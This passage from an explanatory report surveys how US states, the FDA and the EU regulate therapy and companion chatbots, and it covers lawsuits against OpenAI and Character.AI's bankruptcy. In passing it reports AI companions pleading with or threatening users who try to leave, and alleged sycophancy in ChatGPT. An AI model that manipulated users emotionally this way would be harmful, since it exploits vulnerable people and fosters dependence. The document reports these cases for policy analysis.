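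Other states have adopted parts of this approach. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count at least eight state laws on chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to. Nevada, Utah and Illinois came first, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

### What a ban takes away

Critics of strict regulation answer that many people have no therapist to go back to. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025) similarly objects that federal oversight could cover useful wellness chatbots. Some people also use chatbots because they cost less than therapy, and a ban would not make therapy cheaper.

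How much people lose under the Illinois law depends on what they use instead of a therapy app. Someone who switches to ChatGPT may lose little symptom relief, since the one small trial that compared the two kinds of product found almost no difference. They may lose more safety if the app had staff who could step in. Someone who uses nothing instead loses whatever benefit the app gave, which trials suggest is modest on average for depression. Researchers could estimate these effects by comparing symptoms and use of services in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after the law.

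### Who the companion-chatbot laws cover

By September 2026, twelve states had passed a different kind of law that allows companion chatbots but sets conditions. The table draws on Tobey and colleagues' comparison, with details of the California and New York laws added.

| State | In effect | Chatbots covered | Extra duties towards minors | Distinctive provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Now | Those that sustain a relationship | No | Definition refers to remembering users and messaging them unprompted |
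| California | Now | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Hawaii | Now | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | No exception for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Any that simulates conversation | Yes | Companies must estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Any that simulates conversation | Yes | Bans some chatbots for minors outright |
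| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Any that simulates conversation | Yes | – |
| Georgia | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | Age estimation, where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
| Oregon | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | Further intervention if a user stays suicidal |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | No | – |
| Washington | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes | Chatbots may not claim to be human to anyone |

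California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system with human-like, adaptive responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A system can meet this definition even if the company doesn't market it as a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the definition as slightly broader than New York's.

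SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video-game characters that can't discuss mental health, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. OpenAI would find it hard to claim the productivity exemption for ChatGPT, because many people confide in it as well as using it for tasks like spreadsheets. The law has no exemption for therapy apps, so a product like Woebot could also fall under it.

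### Disclosure and crisis protocols

All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to software, some only at the start and others repeatedly. In California, the duty towards adults applies only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" they were talking to a human. Disclosure helps prevent false beliefs about who is writing but does little about emotional pressure. The woman whose AI companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave knew the companion wasn't real, but the threat still frightened her.

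Every state also requires a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Under SB 243, a company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring the user to a crisis line or similar service.

A company could meet that minimum by showing the same phone number every time. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes when someone remains suicidal after getting the number, the kind of situation alleged in the Raine case.

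From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. The figure will be hard to interpret because it could double if more users are in distress, if the software detects distress better or if the company has more users. It also won't show whether anyone called. SB 243 does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, although Tobey and colleagues mention that wording only in Hawaii's law.

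### Techniques that prolong use

Ten of the twelve laws add duties towards minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, these duties generally include reasonable measures to block sexual content, prevent manipulative efforts to maximise engagement (such as offering points), and prevent emotional manipulation and dependence. Most also call for parental controls.

California's law is an exception because it does not ban rewards, guilt trips or other ways of prolonging a conversation. It requires companies to tell users they know are minors that they are using AI, take steps against sexual content, and remind those users to take a break at least every three hours. The law would not require a reminder for a teenager who chats for two and a half hours every night, or for any adult.

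An earlier draft of the California bill was stricter. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it included a duty to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users on a "variable reinforcement schedule", meaning at unpredictable times, as a slot machine does. The final law omits this clause. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, while Common Sense Media and California's paediatricians supported it. Built In reports that some safety advocates, including a national paediatricians' group, withdrew their support because of late changes to the bill. This does not prove that lobbying removed the clause.

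*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to shape laws in other states by writing safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A law's definitions are an effective place to create such exemptions. If a law exempted general-purpose assistants, it would not cover the products that most people use for support, however strict its remaining rules were.

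Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Under the other laws, a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures, but in Connecticut it has to consider what the model could do, which is a demanding test because the model can write almost anything.

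These rules leave a large gap because their limits on emotional manipulation protect only minors. A companion that tells a 15-year-old "I'll be so lonely without you" would probably breach most of those limits, but none would apply if it sent the same message to a 45-year-old widower.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

US federal law classifies software as a medical device based on its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or condition. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The FDA focuses its oversight on devices that could endanger a patient if they malfunctioned.

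The same model can therefore be a wellness product or a medical device, depending on the use the company intends. It is probably a wellness product if the company sells it as "a calming companion for stressful days", but if the company says it treats generalised anxiety disorder, it is a device and normally needs the FDA's authorisation. When judging intent, the agency can also consider the circumstances in which the company distributes the product. But a customer's decision to use a general-purpose assistant for depression doesn't by itself make the assistant a device.

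This gives companies a reason not to claim any benefit. Developers have to prove a claim that their chatbot treats depression, but they can sell friendship to the same lonely people without such proof. The companion apps whose farewells De Freitas and colleagues tested mostly sell company and entertainment, so the FDA's rules are unlikely to cover the replies that drew the most criticism.

### The FDA's device list

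By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but it said none was for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that don't use AI.

The list has grown since then. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on 29 September 2026, none for a generative AI product that treats a mental health condition. Moen writes for Veisund, which makes its own app, but anyone can check the claim against the public list. The FDA has cleared some digital treatments that aren't conversational AI, including Motivista, which was cleared in July 2026 for symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation.

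The FDA's "none" seems wrong by its own definition. In a later article, *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, Moen points out that the list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism, and the FDA's summary gives autism as an example of a mental illness. This doesn't change the answer for therapy chatbots.

### The advisory meeting and the discussion paper

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its outside advisers how it should assess generative AI for mental health. They considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). Their recommendations covered evidence before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and how the product would fit into a patient's care. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records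 that the chair ruled out a focus on AI tools that are already widely available.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on generative AI in medical devices of every kind. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes its contents. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, and it has long argued for some of the ideas in the FDA paper.

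The FDA's proposal would rate each function of a device on how independently it acts, from giving general information to treating a patient without supervision, and on how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would rank low on both scales, and one that treated severe depression by itself would rank high on both. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the rating for independence. The agency would also look at long, realistic conversations, because a chat that starts with information can drift into treatment.

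Developers would then test the finished product, much as medical schools examine students, and confirm the results in more realistic settings. The proposed tests cover both missed emergencies and needless alarms, since sending everyone to hospital also does harm. They also check for empathy and for "coercive language", which could catch a chatbot that pleads with patients to stay. But none of the ten test areas that Innolitics lists covers emotional dependence, so a polite, accurate chatbot could pass them all even if patients came to need it every night.

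The most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a trial tests one version of a model that may change within months. Someone who takes the precautionary view would object that part of the experiment would then be run on paying patients. Monitoring only current users would also miss people who have stopped using the device.

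Hundreds of patients, clinicians and companies commented, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but insists that the framework shouldn't cover software outside the legal definition of a device, which would exclude most companion apps.

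### A therapy chatbot on the telephone

A small federal pilot, TEMPO, already allows one AI therapy service to treat patients without FDA authorisation. Under the terms in the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency can agree not to enforce its premarket requirements for selected devices, including devices for depression and anxiety. In return, companies collect data on how patients do, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation later. Clinicians must supervise the treatment. The FDA plans to take up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine.

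Four companies had joined the FDA pilot by September 2026, two of them in mental health, according to MedTech Dive. SonderMind offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic's Unpacked uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to people on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. Sessions are 20-minute phone calls, and patients need only a landline. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

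Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) reports that Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, among others. These exclusions make the pilot safer, but its results won't apply to many of the people who face the greatest risk from chatbots.

Limbic's best published evidence comes from a trial with 227 volunteers who had concerns such as worry or low mood. Each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or the same kind of model inside Limbic's system, which checks messages in both directions. Clinicians who didn't know who or what had conducted each session scored the transcripts on a scale for human therapists. Limbic's system averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. Innolitics notes that a good transcript doesn't show that a patient got better.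 In McFadyen and colleagues' trial, another Limbic product reduced symptoms no more than a workbook did.

The software that looks for risk in users' messages had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of risky messages that the software catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.69 could mean that the software catches 69 of every 100 risky messages and that 31 of every 100 alarms are false. The same score could also mean that the software catches 93 of every 100 risky messages and that 45 of every 100 alarms are false. The second case would be much safer for patients but more tiring for staff, and the score alone doesn't show which case applies.

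Medicare's payment method is as relevant to manipulation as the safety checks. The pilot is tied to a payment scheme that rewards improvement in patients' health, so Limbic gains nothing from an extra hour of conversation unless it helps the patient. This is close to what the developers who object to engagement rewards have asked for, but the scheme still gives a company a reason to prefer patients who are likely to improve.

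The pilot also shows how far regulators disagree. The FDA is letting an AI agent deliver therapy by phone, while Illinois forbids licensed professionals to let AI deliver therapy. The FDA's promise not to enforce its own rules doesn't suspend state law, so Limbic would probably need a court ruling or a change in the law to offer Unpacked in Illinois without legal risk.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

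The European Union's AI Act regulates manipulation directly, whether or not a product claims to treat anyone. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

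If a companion app answers "I should get to bed" with "Please don't leave, I need you!", the message is arguably deceptive because it implies a need that software is generally assumed not to have. Whether it is "purposefully" manipulative is less clear if the model learned it from human writing. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a company need not intend the harm for the ban to apply. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its designers intending it.

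De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a plea can change what people do. It is harder to show that it appreciably impaired their judgement, because most of those who replied repeated that they were leaving.

The biggest obstacle to applying the ban is its requirement of significant harm, since one plea added less than half a minute to a conversation. The recitals allow harm to accumulate over time, so a regulator could build a case around a user who lost hours of sleep every night and became ill. It would need evidence from the app's records that the pleas, and not the user's insomnia, kept the conversations going. The ban therefore suits extreme cases much better than the everyday pleas that the audit recorded.

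A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would help a regulator acting for a child, or for someone whose mental illness amounts to a disability. Loneliness isn't on the list, and this ban also requires significant harm.

According to the recitals, the bans shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A therapy chatbot may therefore press a patient to stay for the last step of an exposure exercise. A companion app wouldn't qualify for this protection just by calling its conversations therapeutic.

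### Emotion recognition and the medical exception

The AI Act also has rules on emotion recognition, but they don't cover most emotionally adaptive chatbots. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The rules therefore apply to a voice system that detects grief from pitch and pauses, but not to a chatbot that infers it from the words "I still set the table for two."

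The EU AI Act bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, and the medical exception as covering real therapeutic use but not general monitoring of well-being. A university could therefore offer a voice chatbot that is a certified medical device for treating depression, but not one that listens to students' voices to see who seems stressed. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, and people must be told about it.

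A companion chatbot can respond to a typed goodbye by pleading with the user to stay, which involves no emotion recognition in the legal sense. Oddly, a therapy service that listened for distress to alert a clinician could face more duties under these rules than the companion app.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

American states have also turned to older laws against misleading consumers. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people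 to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety.

OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. It points to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and says it wants rules for the whole industry. The states are asking for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving AI, which has little to do with mental health.

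Consumer protection law gives states an advantage over grieving parents, who usually have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. A state can often win by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. OpenAI has said publicly that it doesn't aim to maximise the time people spend using ChatGPT. The suits may bring to light internal records of how the company chose between versions of the chatbot, which could support or undermine that statement.

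*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that similar claims against Meta won $942 million, but 42 attorneys general took part in that litigation. Only eight are suing OpenAI, and all but one are Republicans. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have also passed companion-chatbot laws, but these don't take effect until 2027, so the three states are testing what existing law can do first.

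Florida sued OpenAI in June, the first state to do so, and British Columbia followed in September. Florida's suit also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers which chatbot features they might ban, whether or not the state wins.

### The complaint about Replika

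The complaint about Replika bears more directly on retention, but it has less legal force. In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate the app's maker, Luka. They alleged that Luka used deceptive marketing to attract vulnerable people and designed Replika to make them emotionally dependent. Such a complaint doesn't start a court case, and the FTC can decline to act on it.

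That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI but not Luka, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, not to accuse companies of wrongdoing.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million over its legal basis for using people's data and its lack of effective age checks. The authority did not decide whether Replika manipulates its users.

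### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its conversation data

Character.AI's bankruptcy raises the question of what happens to years of users' personal conversations when a chatbot company fails. On the same day that the eight states sued OpenAI, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, including some with characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors.

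Several states had been investigating Character.AI since the Setzer lawsuit. They say they identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, which is a weaker claim than a court finding. In the bankruptcy case, they want any sale to protect children and users' data, and they have reserved the right to challenge a sale.

They also point out that Character.AI voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. A buyer of the company could reverse the restriction, except where a law like those taking effect in 2027 prevents it.

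The conversations could be worth a lot to a buyer that wants to keep people talking. The buyer could use Character.AI's logs to train a model for engagement, as Chai did with its own logs. If the logs stay linked to accounts, the buyer could also see which replies worked on a particular person. US health privacy law would still protect a hospital's records if the hospital closed, but it generally doesn't cover what people tell a companion app, even when the character calls itself a therapist.
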